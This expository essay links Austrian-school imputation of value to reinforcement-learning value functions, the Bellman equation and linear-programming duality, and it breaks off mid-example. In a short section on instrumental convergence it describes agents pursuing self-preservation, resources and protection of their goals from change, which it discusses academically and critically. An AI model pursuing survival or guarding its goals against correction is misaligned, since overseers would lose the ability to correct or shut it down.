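# Imputed Value in Learned Agents and the Roots of Instrumental Convergence

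## Means, ends and the values a learning agent stores

An agent pursuing an end has to obtain other things along the way, and it comes to treat those things as valuable too. Economists call this assignment of value from an end to its means *imputation*, and those of the Austrian school argued from 1871 onward about how it works. Much the same problem arises whenever rewards arrive late in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. The problem also bears on *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different goals would pursue similar means.

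In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent in mazes containing keys and locked chests. The agent picks up any key it comes across, opening a chest uses up one key, and only opening chests earns reward. The agent learned to seek keys, including some it had no chest for. Some key-seeking is expected, since the agent needs keys to open chests, but it is harder to say what sort of value the keys now have for it. The agent may value keys only as a means of opening chests, or collecting them may have become a second aim that would persist even without chests. Both kinds of agent behave alike as long as keys are scarce and chests plentiful.

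### Terminal and instrumental value

*Terminal value* is the worth something has for its own sake, and *instrumental value* is the worth it has because it helps bring about something else. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, on the site Read the Sequences, illustrates the difference with a shopper who pockets car keys in order to drive to the supermarket for chocolate. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, the shopper takes the keys back out, because they were valuable only as a means of getting the chocolate.

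An instrumental desire also depends on beliefs. Someone who wants to give a sick sister penicillin to save her will stop wanting to give it if they become convinced that it causes pneumonia, even though their wish to save her hasn't changed.

Yudkowsky treats instrumental value as a shortcut for planning. If a state usually leads to the desired end, a planner can aim for that state without working out the remaining steps every time. The shortcut fails when the state doesn't lead to the end as usual. Being inside a car is normally a step toward getting to the shop, but not if getting in means ripping off the door with a steam shovel. The essay also compares instrumental and terminal values to two data types that a programming language will not convert into each other. Both are expressed as numbers, so they are easy to confuse.

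According to an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, adding up instrumental value across events can count the same good more than once. Terminal value usually belongs to a single event, where an observer can judge it, but instrumental value depends on what happens afterwards. In the maze, an observer who credits the agent with the value of a chest for holding a key, and again for opening the chest, has counted that value twice.

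An observer can't always tell from a person's choice whether they value what they chose as an end or as a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant watches. She may prefer the taste of vegetables, or she may hate them and eat them for her health. Her choice fits both explanations, but the assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for a healthier ice cream in the second.

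### Menger's orders of goods

Carl Menger, the Viennese economist who founded the Austrian school, set out the chain from means to ends in his *Principles of Economics* (1871). Bread satisfies a want directly, so Menger called it a good of *first order*. Flour satisfies no want by itself, but it is used to make bread, so it is a good of second order, as are the fuel, the salt and the baker's labour. Wheat and the mill that grinds it are goods of third order, and the field where the wheat grows is of fourth order. In the passage that the Mises Institute reprints as *The Causal Connections Between Goods*, Menger warned that a good's order describes only how far it stands from a want in a particular use, and is not a property of the good itself. Water, for example, is a good of first order when someone drinks it and of second order when a baker adds it to dough.

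Menger argued that the goods used to make a product get their value from the value people expect the product to have. Flour has value because people expect to value the bread, and wheat because they expect to value the flour. Many economists of the time held the opposite view, that products have value because valuable things went into making them. Menger thought this one of the worst errors in economics. In the excerpt *The Value of Goods of Higher Order*, from Mises Daily, he pointed out that it leaves the value of land unexplained, since nobody made the land out of anything.

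Someone who holds saltpetre, sulphur and charcoal today, with the labour and equipment to combine them, will have gunpowder in three months. The value of these ingredients today depends on what gunpowder is expected to be worth then, which may be more or less than it is worth now. Similarly, equipment for making artificial ice can have value in winter, even when ice is worthless, because people expect to value ice in summer. Menger added that a good of higher order keeps its value only as long as it serves to produce something people expect to value. By this standard, the agent in the maze should place no value on a spare key once the last chest is open.

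Menger's follower Friedrich von Wieser made the same point in *Natural Value*, writing that the value of a production good rests on "the anticipated value of the anticipated return". He also saw that the chain of orders does not settle how to divide a product's value among the means that produce it, which he called the problem of imputation. Bread needs flour, a baker and an oven, and knowing what the loaf is worth does not tell us how much of that worth belongs to each. Menger's loss rule, under which a means is worth whatever its owner would lose without it, was one of several answers.

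### Reward is the score, value is the forecast

Researchers usually model a reinforcement learner's situation as a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definitions, which a very small maze can illustrate. The maze has three squares in a row, with a locked chest on the left square, a key on the right one and the agent in the middle, empty-handed. The agent picks up the key by stepping onto its square. Stepping onto the chest's square with the key opens the chest, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode.

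A *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. Standing in the middle square with the key is a different state from standing there without it. An *action* is a choice the agent can make in a state, here a step left or right. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each possible next state after an action, and in this maze every step succeeds. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, such as "go right without the key and left with it". A policy may also assign probabilities to several actions in the same state.

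*Reward* is the number the agent receives after each action, and it is the only source of terminal value in the model. Opening the chest gives a reward of 1, and every other action, including picking up the key, gives 0.

The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they come. With γ at 0.9, a chest that opens one step later counts for nine tenths as much. The *return* is the total of discounted rewards from some moment on:

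return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the next action, r₁ the reward for the one after, and so on. The *state value* is the return the agent can expect from a given state if it follows a given policy. A *value function* gives this value for every state. Under the sensible policy above, the agent starts in the middle and gets 0 for fetching the key, 0 for stepping back and 1 for the chest. Its starting state therefore has a value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

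| State | Reward for the next step | State value |
|---|---|---|
| Middle square, no key | 0 | 0.81 |
| Right square, key in hand | 0 | 0.9 |
| Middle square, key in hand | 1 | 1 |

The *action value* is the expected return from taking a particular action first and following the policy afterwards. At the start, stepping right has an action value of 0.81. Stepping left has an action value of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, because the agent reaches a chest it cannot open and wastes two steps going there and back. The *advantage* of an action is its action value minus the state value, so it measures how much better or worse the action is than the policy's average from the same state. Here the advantage is zero for stepping right and about −0.15 for stepping left.

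In the table, the state value rises while the reward is still zero. Fetching the key earns no reward, but it moves the agent into a state from which it expects more reward later. Like flour that nobody wants to eat, the key is valuable for what it leads to. Marklund and colleagues make the same distinction, saying that the reward function expresses the terminal goals and the value function covers whatever matters because it leads to later reward.

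The 0.9 in the table is the value of the whole state, which includes the agent's position as well as the key, and not the value of the key alone. Suppose the agent stands in the middle with the key in hand. If someone takes the key and puts it back on the right square, the state value drops from 1 to 0.81. If someone destroys the key instead, and the maze holds no other, the value drops from 1 to 0. The same key accounts for a difference of 0.19 or of 1, depending on how easily the agent could replace it.

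Reward also differs from value in that the environment supplies it at each step, while the agent has to estimate value from experience and can get it wrong. Estimating value is hard partly because of *credit assignment*, the problem of working out which earlier states or actions deserve credit for a later reward, which Pignatelli and colleagues trace to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky. Many agents, including the one Langosco and colleagues trained, keep the estimate in a part called the *critic*, while a second part, the *actor*, chooses the actions. "The agent values keys" can therefore mean that the critic's estimate rises when a key is near, or that the actor has a settled tendency to walk toward keys. The two usually occur together because the actor learns from the critic, but either can occur without the other.

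All of this assumes that a single stream of numbers can capture an agent's goals. Reinforcement learning researchers call this assumption the *reward hypothesis*. In Richard Sutton's formulation, every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. Later work has established conditions under which the hypothesis holds. Equating terminal value with the reward function is thus a modelling choice, and a reader can accept it for the maze while doubting that human ends fit into one number.

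Removing every chest from the maze would help show how the agent values keys. If its forecasts are accurate, it will lose interest in keys at once. If it stores an outdated forecast, it will keep fetching keys for a while, but further experience of earning nothing should wear the habit away. A third possibility is *conflation*, in which the value of a state becomes part of the reward itself, so the agent is rewarded for keys themselves. More training would then only make it better at collecting them.

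### Instrumental convergence

Keys can serve more than one end. An agent that earns its reward by leaving through a locked door would want them too, and so would one that earns it by reaching something behind that door. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, made a general thesis out of this sort of overlap. It holds that there are several instrumental values whose attainment makes an agent more likely to reach its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Bostrom concludes that these values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". ("Final" here means what "terminal" means above.)

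Survival is the standard example of a convergent instrumental goal. An agent may place no terminal value on its own existence, but if its goal lies in the future and it could help achieve that goal by continuing to exist, it has a reason to survive. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists other candidates from the literature, including resources, information, keeping one's options open and protecting one's final goals from change. Tarsney also explains that the instrumental convergence thesis, if true, would be useful because an observer who knows nothing about an agent's final goals could still predict some of its instrumental ones, provided the agent is at least minimally rational about means.

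Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, identifies two claims in Bostrom's sentence, the second inferred from the first. Goal Realization is the claim that some means would raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those means. Someone can accept Goal Realization and doubt Goal Pursuit, because Goal Realization considers goals one at a time, while agents usually have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others to one. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because the welfare of other people and the rule of law matter too. How much of a means agents would pursue is a separate question.

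Learning creates another gap between the two claims. A means can be useful to an agent that hasn't learned that it is. Bostrom allows for this, saying that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise instrumental values. An agent can also keep pursuing a means that is no longer useful, for example if its stored values are out of date. The power-seeking theorems, mathematical results about which options most reward functions favour, mainly concern agents that already choose optimally, but a trained agent's behaviour depends on the values it has learned.

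The likeness between Menger's flour and the agent's key is exact for a fully specified MDP, where the value function belongs to the same mathematics as the economist's *shadow price*, which is how much the best achievable total changes when one more unit of something becomes available. Outside that setting it is an analogy. Menger's bakers have their own wants and value single goods, such as a sack of flour, whereas a learning agent has a reward function that someone else chose, and its forecasts apply to whole states. From here on, each comparison is labeled as exact or as an analogy.

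## The Austrian dispute over dividing a product's value among its inputs

Flour, a baker and an oven make bread only in combination, so the value of the loaf belongs to all of them together. Smart (1910) wrote in *An Introduction to the Theory of Value* that in such cases the "good" we have to value is really a group.

Producers nevertheless need a separate figure for each input. Von Wieser imagined a producer whose return falls short of the outlay. Someone who knows only the total return and total outlay cannot tell whether to save on labour, save on machinery, use more of either or give up. Yet producers do make these decisions, and those in the same industry often replace hand labour with machines at about the same time. Wieser concluded that they must have a rule for dividing the return, and that economists had failed to identify it.

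Earlier economists had explained each input's share of the product separately. In *The Austrian Economists*, Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, like Wieser a leading follower of Menger, complained that their explanations were circular, because each took as given a share that another had calculated as a remainder. To explain rent, they paid labour, capital and the manager first and gave the landowner the remainder. To explain the entrepreneur's profit, they took rent as known and gave the entrepreneur the remainder. Ricardo gave the capitalist what remained after wages, and F. A. Walker gave the labourer what remained after everyone else was paid.

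### The judge and the farmer

Most of the few writers who saw the problem asked which part of the product each input had physically made. Wieser thought this question unanswerable and compared the economist's real task to a judge's. (His German term for imputation, *Zurechnung*, comes from the law, where it means charging an act to someone.) A murder requires a perpetrator, a victim, a weapon and an opportunity, and a historian could trace its causes back through the murderer's upbringing and beyond. The judge charges the whole deed to the one person whom the law holds responsible. The judge can do this without denying the other causes, because they don't matter for deciding whom to punish.

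A crop depends on air, weather and work that people did long ago, but a farmer credits it only to things that are useful, scarce and under the farmer's control, since only these need looking after. If two fields receive the same seed, manure and labour but one yields more, the farmer credits the extra crop to the better soil, although that soil would have yielded nothing without seed. A division of credit is good if it leads to good decisions, so people who face different decisions may need different divisions.

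### Menger's loss rule

Under Menger's loss rule, an input is worth the difference between the best result its owner can get with it and the best result the owner can get without it. In the second case, the owner can rearrange the remaining inputs. Böhm-Bawerk illustrated this with a peasant who has three sacks of corn: one to eat, one to sow and one to fatten poultry. If the first sack burns, he bakes his bread from the third and fattens no poultry. He would give up the poultry whichever sack he lost, so each sack is worth only the poultry that one sack can fatten.

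Menger observed that producers can also reduce most losses by rearranging their inputs. A farmer who loses the manure for one field can still grow something there. The farmer may also be able to take a replacement from another use, where the return then falls a little, or move the remaining inputs to other work. As a rule, therefore, only part of a product depends on any one input.

By the same rule, the maze agent's key was worth 0.19 if the agent could fetch it again and 1 if it could not. The comparison is exact because each figure is the best return the agent can expect with the key minus the best it can expect without it.

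### How three inputs worth 4 each make a product worth 10

Wieser called Menger the only writer who had attempted a thorough solution, but then gave an example in which Menger's rule seemed to fail. Three inputs, combined in the best way, make a product worth 10. If the owner instead added each one to a different group of inputs, each would raise that group's return by 3, for a total of 9. An owner who loses one of the three loses the product worth 10 but can still earn 3 from each of the other two elsewhere, so the net loss is 10 − 6 = 4. Menger's rule therefore values each input at 4 and all three at 12, although the most anyone can make with them is 10.

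Menger's rule gives a total that is 2 too high because it counts the same surplus three times. The best combination is worth 1 more than the inputs' separate uses. Losing any one input means losing this surplus as well as the 3 that input could have earned elsewhere, so the rule assigns the whole surplus to each of the three inputs.

Wieser also disliked that the rule depends on second-best plans. Suppose the same inputs could earn only 2 each elsewhere. Losing one would now reduce the owner's return from 10 to 4, so each input would be valued at 6 and the three values would sum to 18. Two owners with identical inputs and plans, both expecting a product worth 10, would have to value their inputs differently if one had a poorer fallback, and that owner would value them more highly. Wieser thought value should follow from the plan that people expect to carry out.

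Böhm-Bawerk replied that the three values of 4 should not be added together, a defence that Biľo (2005) reports in detail in *Imputation and Value in the works of Menger, Böhm-Bawerk and Wieser*. He argued that an input is worth 4 only when it is the last one needed to complete the group. Any of the three can be that last input, but only one at a time.

| Inputs lost | What the rest can earn | Total loss |
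|---|---|---|
| One | 6 | 4 |
| Two | 3 | 7 |
| Three | 0 | 10 |

The first loss costs 4 and each further loss costs 3, so an owner who loses the inputs one after another loses 10 in all. The rule goes wrong only when someone treats every input as the first to go. (Averaging over all the orders in which they could go gives 3⅓ each. This is the Shapley value, which a later section explains.)

Böhm-Bawerk added that an owner selling a single input needs to value it at 4. Suppose the owner divides the product's value of 10 equally, values each input at 3⅓ and accepts an offer of 3.5 for one. The sale brings in 3.5 and the other two inputs earn 6, for a total of 9.5 instead of 10. He was right about the sale of one input, but 4 doesn't work as a price for all three, since a buyer who paid 12 for the set would lose 2 by making the product.

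*Natural Value* defines an input's *productive contribution* as its share of the product when everything goes as planned, and all the contributions add up to the whole. Menger calculated a larger quantity, which the book calls "the share dependent upon its co-operation". When a farmer loses a cart-horse, Wieser argued, the farmer loses the horse's contribution and also part of what the rest of the farm would have contributed. Menger and Wieser agree on how much poorer the farmer is, but Menger attributes the whole loss to the horse. In Biľo's account, Böhm-Bawerk objected to Wieser's distinction because an economist who equates value with the contribution has given up the principle that a good is worth the utility that depends on it.

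### Wieser's equations

To calculate the contributions, Wieser relied on the fact that most inputs go into many different products. Let x, y and z be the values of one unit of three inputs, and suppose that the inputs to each product are together worth exactly what the product is worth. Three products then give three equations:

x + y = 100

2x + 3z = 290

4y + 5z = 590

The first equation gives y = 100 − x, and the second gives z = (290 − 2x)/3. Substituting both into the third gives x = 40, so y = 60 and z = 70. With these values, the inputs used in each product add up exactly to the product's value.

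The method works only if the inputs appear in enough different combinations. Wieser imagined a hunter whose life depends on killing a tiger with his last cartridge. If success is worth 100, the rifle and cartridge are worth 100 together, and the only equation is x + y = 100. Values of 40 and 60 satisfy it, and so do 99 and 1. Menger's rule does give an answer here, but because the hunter loses everything if he loses either item, it values each at 100 and the pair at 200. A maze with one irreplaceable key and one chest has the same structure. Removing either lowers the agent's return by 1, so the rule credits them with 2 in total, although the agent's whole return is only 1.

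Trade and industry usually supply the comparisons that the hunter lacks. Wieser described an artist who makes an admired vessel from pewter. If this were the only artist and the only suitable piece of pewter in the world, nobody could divide the vessel's value between them. But people also make cheap household articles from pewter, which shows that little of the vessel's value belongs to the metal. When the artist works in gold, gold's other uses show that a much larger share belongs to the metal.

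Wieser was confident that an economy offers at least as many combinations of inputs as there are kinds of input. Iron and coal go into many products, and even changing the quantities in one combination gives a new equation. He allowed an exception for two inputs that are always used together. He also warned that an economist who treats all labour as one input, all land as another and all capital as a third has too few equations, and can conclude only that the three jointly produce everything and that none produces anything alone.

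Wieser acknowledged that nobody solves the whole system at once. People start from values they already know, try them on a new case and correct them. If a line of production returns more than usual, producers expand it and draw inputs away from other lines until they have again found the most favourable plan.

Too many equations also cause a problem, which Biľo points out Wieser never mentioned. Suppose a fourth product takes one unit each of the inputs valued at 40 and 70 and is worth 120. The inputs come to only 110, so no values of x, y and z satisfy all four equations. Wieser's description of trial and correction suggests that producers would make more of the fourth product, and its value would fall until the figures agreed. But then the values of the products depend on how much of each people make, so nobody can take them as given and work backwards to the values of the inputs.

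A system with the right number of equations can still give some inputs negative values, as Kurz (2022) notes in *Re-reading Carl Menger's Grundsätze*. This happens in Wieser's own example if the third product is worth 920 instead of 590, which gives x = −5, y = 105 and z = 100. The negative value makes no economic sense, because an owner who can leave an input idle has no reason to value it below zero. It is a sign that the plan is wrong, since no best plan would include all three products at these returns. Linear programming, which the next section takes up, finds the plan and the input values together.

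Despite these difficulties, Kurz credits Wieser with seeing that the values must be calculated simultaneously, whereas Menger had worked backwards from the finished good to its inputs. Biľo is less generous. He heads his chapter on Wieser "traitor of tradition" and places him in the line of Léon Walras, the economist who explained all prices in an economy as the joint solution of a system of equations. Caldwell, in *Wieser, Hayek and Equilibrium Theory*, disputes a similar reading and denies that Wieser advocated Walras's approach, known as general equilibrium theory.

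### Substitutes and the residue

Böhm-Bawerk approached the division by asking which inputs an owner could replace. If a few cartloads of bricks are destroyed on a building site, the builder brings in others and the house goes up as planned. The only loss is the less important use those other bricks would have had. Böhm-Bawerk called the value of that lost use the *substitution value* of the bricks. They can't be worth more than that to the builder, however valuable the house is.

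His procedure, as Wieser reports it, is to deduct the replaceable inputs at their substitution value and give the remainder to the input that the owner can't replace. If a harvest is worth 100, and the peasant could replace the seed for 20 and the hired labour for 50, the land gets 30. Böhm-Bawerk thought people reason this way all the time, with the peasant crediting the remainder to the land, the mine-owner to the mine and the merchant to personal ability.

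The procedure gives only a range of values for inputs that have other uses but no replacement. In Biľo's example, two inputs yield 60 together, while the first could earn 20 by itself and the second 30. The first is worth at least 20, because it could earn that without the second, and at most 30, because the second could earn the other 30 without it. By the same reasoning, the second is worth between 30 and 40. Their separate earnings account for 50, and the procedure doesn't determine how to divide the remaining 10 between them.

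Wieser objected that a group can contain several irreplaceable inputs. If a mine needs its owner's management and neither can be replaced, the residue must be divided between them, and the hunter's problem returns. His second objection was that replaceable inputs get their value from their other uses, where they are also combined with other inputs, so finding their substitution value seems to require having already divided the value of those other products.

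Böhm-Bawerk answered the second objection by arguing that the chain ends in facts people can observe. Suppose inputs A, B and C yield 10 together, while another unit of A yields 8 together with D and E. If the first group loses its A, the owner can replace it with the A from the second group. This gives up the 8, but D and E can yield 4.5 in another use, so the loss is 3.5. The owner now knows what an A is worth to the first group without having divided the 8 among A, D and E.

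This refutes the charge of circularity but helps less with the case of the mine and its manager. Böhm-Bawerk held that each irreplaceable input gets the full value of the product when its own loss is in question. That answer works for someone deciding how hard to try to keep the manager, but it doesn't divide the mine's earnings.

### Marginal products and when they use up the whole

The Austrians went on debating imputation until the end of the 1930s. Friedrich Hayek, a follower of Wieser's, restated the difficulty in a 1926 essay, "Some Remarks on the Problem of Imputation". He wrote that marginal utility explains the value of a good that satisfies a want directly and on its own, but does not immediately apply to goods that satisfy wants only in combination. He thought economic theory as a whole depended on explaining how such goods get their value.

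The theory of marginal productivity already offered another answer. An input's *marginal product* is the change in output when its quantity changes by a small unit and the other inputs stay the same. Stigler (1937), in *The Economics of Carl Menger*, read the loss rule as an early version of this theory and judged it "essentially correct" as far as it went. Menger had insisted that producers can vary the proportions of their inputs, unlike the fixed proportions of elements in a chemical compound, so a farm that loses a little labour can carry on with slightly less labour per field. According to Stigler, Menger failed to make clear that the units have to be small and that returns have to diminish as an input increases.

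Wieser's example violates the first of these conditions, since the owner can lose only a whole input, and the product then disappears. Stigler considered Wieser's and Böhm-Bawerk's return to assuming fixed proportions a real setback. This is a little harsh on Wieser, who noted that changing the quantities in a group gives a new equation. He also quoted with approval the doctrine that the return to the last labourer an employer hires determines the wage rate. Böhm-Bawerk traced this doctrine to Johann Heinrich von Thünen.

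Menger never asked whether values found in this way add up to the whole product, as Stigler also observed. They do if production has *constant returns to scale*, which means that doubling every input exactly doubles the output. Let F(L, K) be the crop from L workers and K fields. Constant returns mean that F(tL, tK) = tF(L, K) for any multiple t. Differentiating both sides with respect to t and setting t to 1 gives a case of Euler's theorem:

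L × (marginal product of a worker) + K × (marginal product of a field) = F(L, K)

Suppose a farm with L workers and K fields produces a crop of 10√(LK), so four workers on nine fields produce 60. The marginal product of a worker is 7.5 and that of a field is 3⅓. If each worker and field is credited with its marginal product, the workers' shares total 30 and the fields' shares total 30, which leaves nothing over.

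The same farm shows how much the size of the unit matters. Losing one worker would reduce the crop by 8.04, and losing one field would reduce it by 3.43. Valuing every worker and field at these figures gives a total of about 63, which is more than the actual crop of 60. Valuing them by what one more worker or field would add gives about 57.5, which is too little. Both totals approach 60 as the units get smaller. If all the workers are treated as one unit and all the fields as another, losing either would eliminate the whole crop, so the total is 120.

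If returns to scale are not constant, using small units doesn't help. Suppose the crop is L × K, so that doubling both inputs quadruples it. Four workers and nine fields now produce 36. The marginal product of a worker is 9 and that of a field is 4, so the workers' total is 36 and the fields' total is also 36. A farmer who paid for every input by its marginal product would owe twice the harvest. When doubling the inputs less than doubles the output, paying by marginal product leaves part of the harvest unassigned.

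Constant returns are not enough either, because each input must also have a well-defined marginal product. In Wieser's example, tripling all three inputs may well triple the product. But losing one input costs 4, while an extra input of the same kind could only go to another group, where it would add 3 at best. The three inputs are therefore worth 12 in total if valued by loss and 9 if valued by gain. Any set of values between 3 and 4 that adds up to 10 is consistent with the best plan, so productivity alone does not determine each input's value.

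### Using a value to decide and to pay

Klaus Hennings, a historian of the Austrian school whom Biľo quotes, concluded that the two sides were solving different problems. Menger and Böhm-Bawerk wanted to know how much an input matters to a producer, which determines what the producer would pay for it. Supply and demand then set its price, and the inputs' shares have to add up to the product's value only at that stage. Böhm-Bawerk drew a similar distinction when he said that a producer may owe the same part of the return to several inputs but can pay it out only once.

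Wieser thought producers needed to know each input's contribution well before they had to pay anyone. If they credited the whole product to labour, they would treat land and machinery as costing nothing and use them carelessly. They would also rank work that yields 100 with a large amount of capital above work that yields 99 with a tenth as much. In general, producers waste inputs they undervalue and hold back inputs they overvalue from jobs those inputs should do.

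But Wieser accepted that contributions are the wrong guide when something might be lost, because they understate the damage, and by more the larger the loss. A farmer deciding whether a day's carting is worth a day of the horse's time should look at the horse's contribution, but when deciding what to spend on a vet, the farmer should ask, as Menger did, what the farm would lose without the horse. Wieser expected private producers to make the first kind of calculation and governments to rely heavily on the second, for instance when a large part of a nation's workforce is in danger at once.

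Wieser also did not think that contributions determine who should receive the income. A communist state could give the whole product to its labourers, and he conceded that this might be just. Its planners would still have to credit part of the harvest to the land, or they would not know which fields were worth ploughing.

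## Value functions as imputed prices

Wieser took a production plan as given and worked back from it to the values of the inputs. Linear programming, which mathematicians and economists developed about half a century after *Natural Value*, finds the plan and the input values together. A reinforcement learner's problem can also be written as a linear program, in which the input values are the learner's value function.

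### The range of prices in Wieser's example

A linear program asks how much of each activity to carry out so that some total is as large as possible. Both the total and the limits on it have to be sums of the amounts multiplied by fixed numbers. In Wieser's example, three inputs make a product worth 10 together or earn 3 each elsewhere. Let x be the amount of the joint product, and let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be the amounts of the three inputs that go to other uses. The owner has one unit of each input and wants to

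maximize 10x + 3s₁ + 3s₂ + 3s₃

subject to x + s₁ ≤ 1, x + s₂ ≤ 1 and x + s₃ ≤ 1,

with no amount below zero. The best plan is to make one unit of the joint product, for a total of 10.

Every linear program has a partner, the *dual*, whose solution gives a shadow price for each limited resource. McCarl and Spreen (2020), in *Duality in Linear Programming*, explain these prices by imagining a buyer who wants all the owner's resources for the smallest possible payment. The buyer has to pay at least as much for the resources as the goods made from them are worth. Here the buyer's problem is to

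minimize p₁ + p₂ + p₃

subject to p₁ + p₂ + p₃ ≥ 10, with each price at least 3.

The smallest possible total payment is 10. Each price must be at least 3, so any two add up to at least 6 and the third can be at most 4. Any three prices within those limits that add up to 10 solve the problem, including 4, 3 and 3, or 3⅓ each.

The ends of this range are the two marginal values from before, 3 for gaining a unit of an input and 4 for losing one. Using smaller units doesn't make them equal, since gaining a tenth of a unit adds 0.3 and losing a tenth subtracts 0.4.

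*Shadow Prices and Sensitivity Analysis in Linear Programming under Degeneracy* (Gal, 1986) surveys research on problems of this kind. The gain from one more unit of a resource equals its lowest price in any solution of the dual, and the loss from one unit less equals its highest. One of the papers Gal covers treats the gain as the most an owner should pay for another unit and the loss as the least the owner should accept for one. This agrees with Böhm-Bawerk's advice not to sell a single input for 3.5. Gal also reports that in 1958 the economist Hirofumi Uzawa, writing about the theory of Menger and Wieser, had already found separate values for an increase and a decrease.

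So Menger's 4 was a correct marginal value, and 3 is too. Wieser was right that some prices add up to exactly 10. But the example has no single correct price for an input.

Wieser had also complained that under Menger's rule an owner's second-best plan affects the values. In the dual, second-best plans determine how wide the range of possible prices is. If each input could earn only 2 elsewhere, its price could be anywhere from 2 to 6, with the total still 10. If each could earn 3⅓ elsewhere, only one set of prices would be possible. The hunter's rifle and last cartridge have no other use, so each can have any price from 0 to 100.

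The dual also removes the negative values that Wieser's equations sometimes give. Suppose the third product is worth 920 and the owner has 3, 5 and 8 units of the three inputs, just enough to make one of each product. Making one of each earns 1,310, and the equations give the first input a value of −5. The owner can earn more, about 1,319, by making none of the first product, about 0.58 of the second and 1.25 of the third. This leaves part of the first input unused, so its price is zero. McCarl and Spreen give the general rule that a resource has a positive price only if the best plan uses all of it.

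### Pricing a visit to a state

*Linear Programming for Large-Scale Markov Decision Problems* (2014) credits the linear program for an MDP to a 1960 paper by Manne. Each activity is now a pair made up of a state and an action, and the planner decides how often the agent should take that action in that state. A visit counts for less the later it comes, so one that happens after t steps counts as γᵗ of a visit. Write μ(s,a) for the expected number of these discounted visits, r(s,a) for the reward, w(s) for the number of runs that start in state s, and P(s′|s,a) for the transition probability. The planner's problem is to

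maximize Σ μ(s,a) r(s,a)

subject to, for every state s′, Σₐ μ(s′,a) = w(s′) + γ Σ μ(s,a) P(s′|s,a),

with no μ below zero. The constraint is a balance of flows. On the left are all the actions the agent takes in s′, and on the right are the runs that start there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. An agent can act in a state only as often as it gets there.

The dual has one price V(s) for each of these constraints:

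minimize Σ w(s) V(s)

subject to V(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) for every state and action.

Suppose an agent stands beside a locked chest worth 10, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. In the first state, the agent holds the key and can either wait or open the chest, which ends the run. In the second, the key is one step away, and the agent can fetch it or wait. In the third, no key exists, and the agent can only wait. One run starts in each state. The first run opens the chest immediately, the second opens it one step later, and the third never opens it. Together, the runs produce 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 discounted openings and a total discounted reward of 19.

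In the dual, opening the chest requires the value of holding the key to be at least 10. Fetching the key requires the value of having it one step away to be at least 0.9 times the value of holding it. The constraints for waiting only keep the values from being negative. The lowest values that satisfy these constraints are 10, 9 and 0, which also add up to 19.

A second run that starts one step from the key would raise the total reward by 9, from 19 to 28, and removing the first such run would lower it by 9, from 19 to 10. *Linear Programming Methods* (2009), a chapter of lecture notes, gives the general result for costs instead of rewards. The best achievable total is the sum of w(s) × V\*(s) over all states, where w(s) is the number of runs that start in state s and V\* is the optimal value function. One more run from state s therefore adds exactly V\*(s), so the optimal value of a state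 is exactly what an economist would call the shadow price of one more run starting there.

### Why these prices are unique

Van Roy (2025) proves in *Linear Programming* that the dual has only one solution, V\*, as long as every state has a positive weight. If a planner starts with any values that satisfy the constraints and lowers each one to the largest right-hand side among its constraints, the new values still satisfy the constraints. Repeating this step lowers the values toward V\*. V\* is therefore at least as low in every state as any other values that satisfy the constraints. Wieser's prices have no such lowest point, because once they add up to 10, one can fall only if another rises.

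The best plans also differ in how many activities they use. In Wieser's example, the owner faces three limits but carries out only one activity. When a plan has fewer active activities than limits, prices are often left undetermined. *Linear Programming Methods* shows that a plan cannot have too few active activities in an MDP where every state is the starting point of some runs. The agent must act in every state, and a plan without randomization uses exactly one action in each, so it has as many active activities as constraints.

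The economic reason is that runs don't compete for anything, whereas Wieser's inputs compete for partners. Each run either has its own key or has none, and adding a run doesn't change the best policy for the others.

Wieser's problem would return if the runs competed for a shared resource. The course notes *Linear programming formulation* show how to add a constraint on the discounted total of some second quantity, such as fuel. Suppose that opening a chest uses one measure of oil and that the three runs share a stock of 1.9 measures, just enough for the best plan. More oil adds nothing, while losing a whole measure lowers the total value by 10, so the price of oil can be anything from 0 to 10. Raising that price by 1 lowers the value of holding the key by 1 and the value of being one step away by 0.9. The planner must therefore divide the same 19 between the oil and the situations, and productivity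 doesn't determine the division.

Without a shared resource, V\* avoids the dispute because it prices whole situations and never divides them among their parts.

### The Bellman equation as imputation

McCarl and Spreen describe a property of the best plan that economists call zero profit. Every activity in the plan returns exactly what its resources are worth at their shadow prices. An activity outside the plan may return less, but never more. In an MDP, taking an action uses up one visit to the present state. It produces a reward now and γ of a visit to whatever state comes next. If the best action returns exactly what the visit is worth and no action returns more, then

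V\*(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V\*(s′) ]

This is the *Bellman equation*, which also defines V\* in reinforcement learning. Read from right to left, it imputes value backward through time. The present state's value is the next state's value multiplied by γ, plus any reward earned on the way. Because of the chest, holding the key is worth 10, being one step from the key is worth 9, and being two steps away is worth 8.1. Menger traced the value of bread back to flour and then to wheat in the same way. For an action outside the best plan, the shortfall is the negative of the advantage defined earlier.

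Menger's method needs a finished good to start from, and many MDPs don't have one. Van Roy gives an example with two states. The agent earns 1 for each step it begins in the first state and nothing in the second. It can try to stay or to move, and either attempt succeeds nine times in ten. The process never ends, and the value of each state depends on the value of the other. With γ at 0.9, the best policy stays in the first state and moves out of the second, so the Bellman equation gives

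V₁ = 1 + 0.81V₁ + 0.09V₂

V₂ = 0.81V₁ + 0.09V₂

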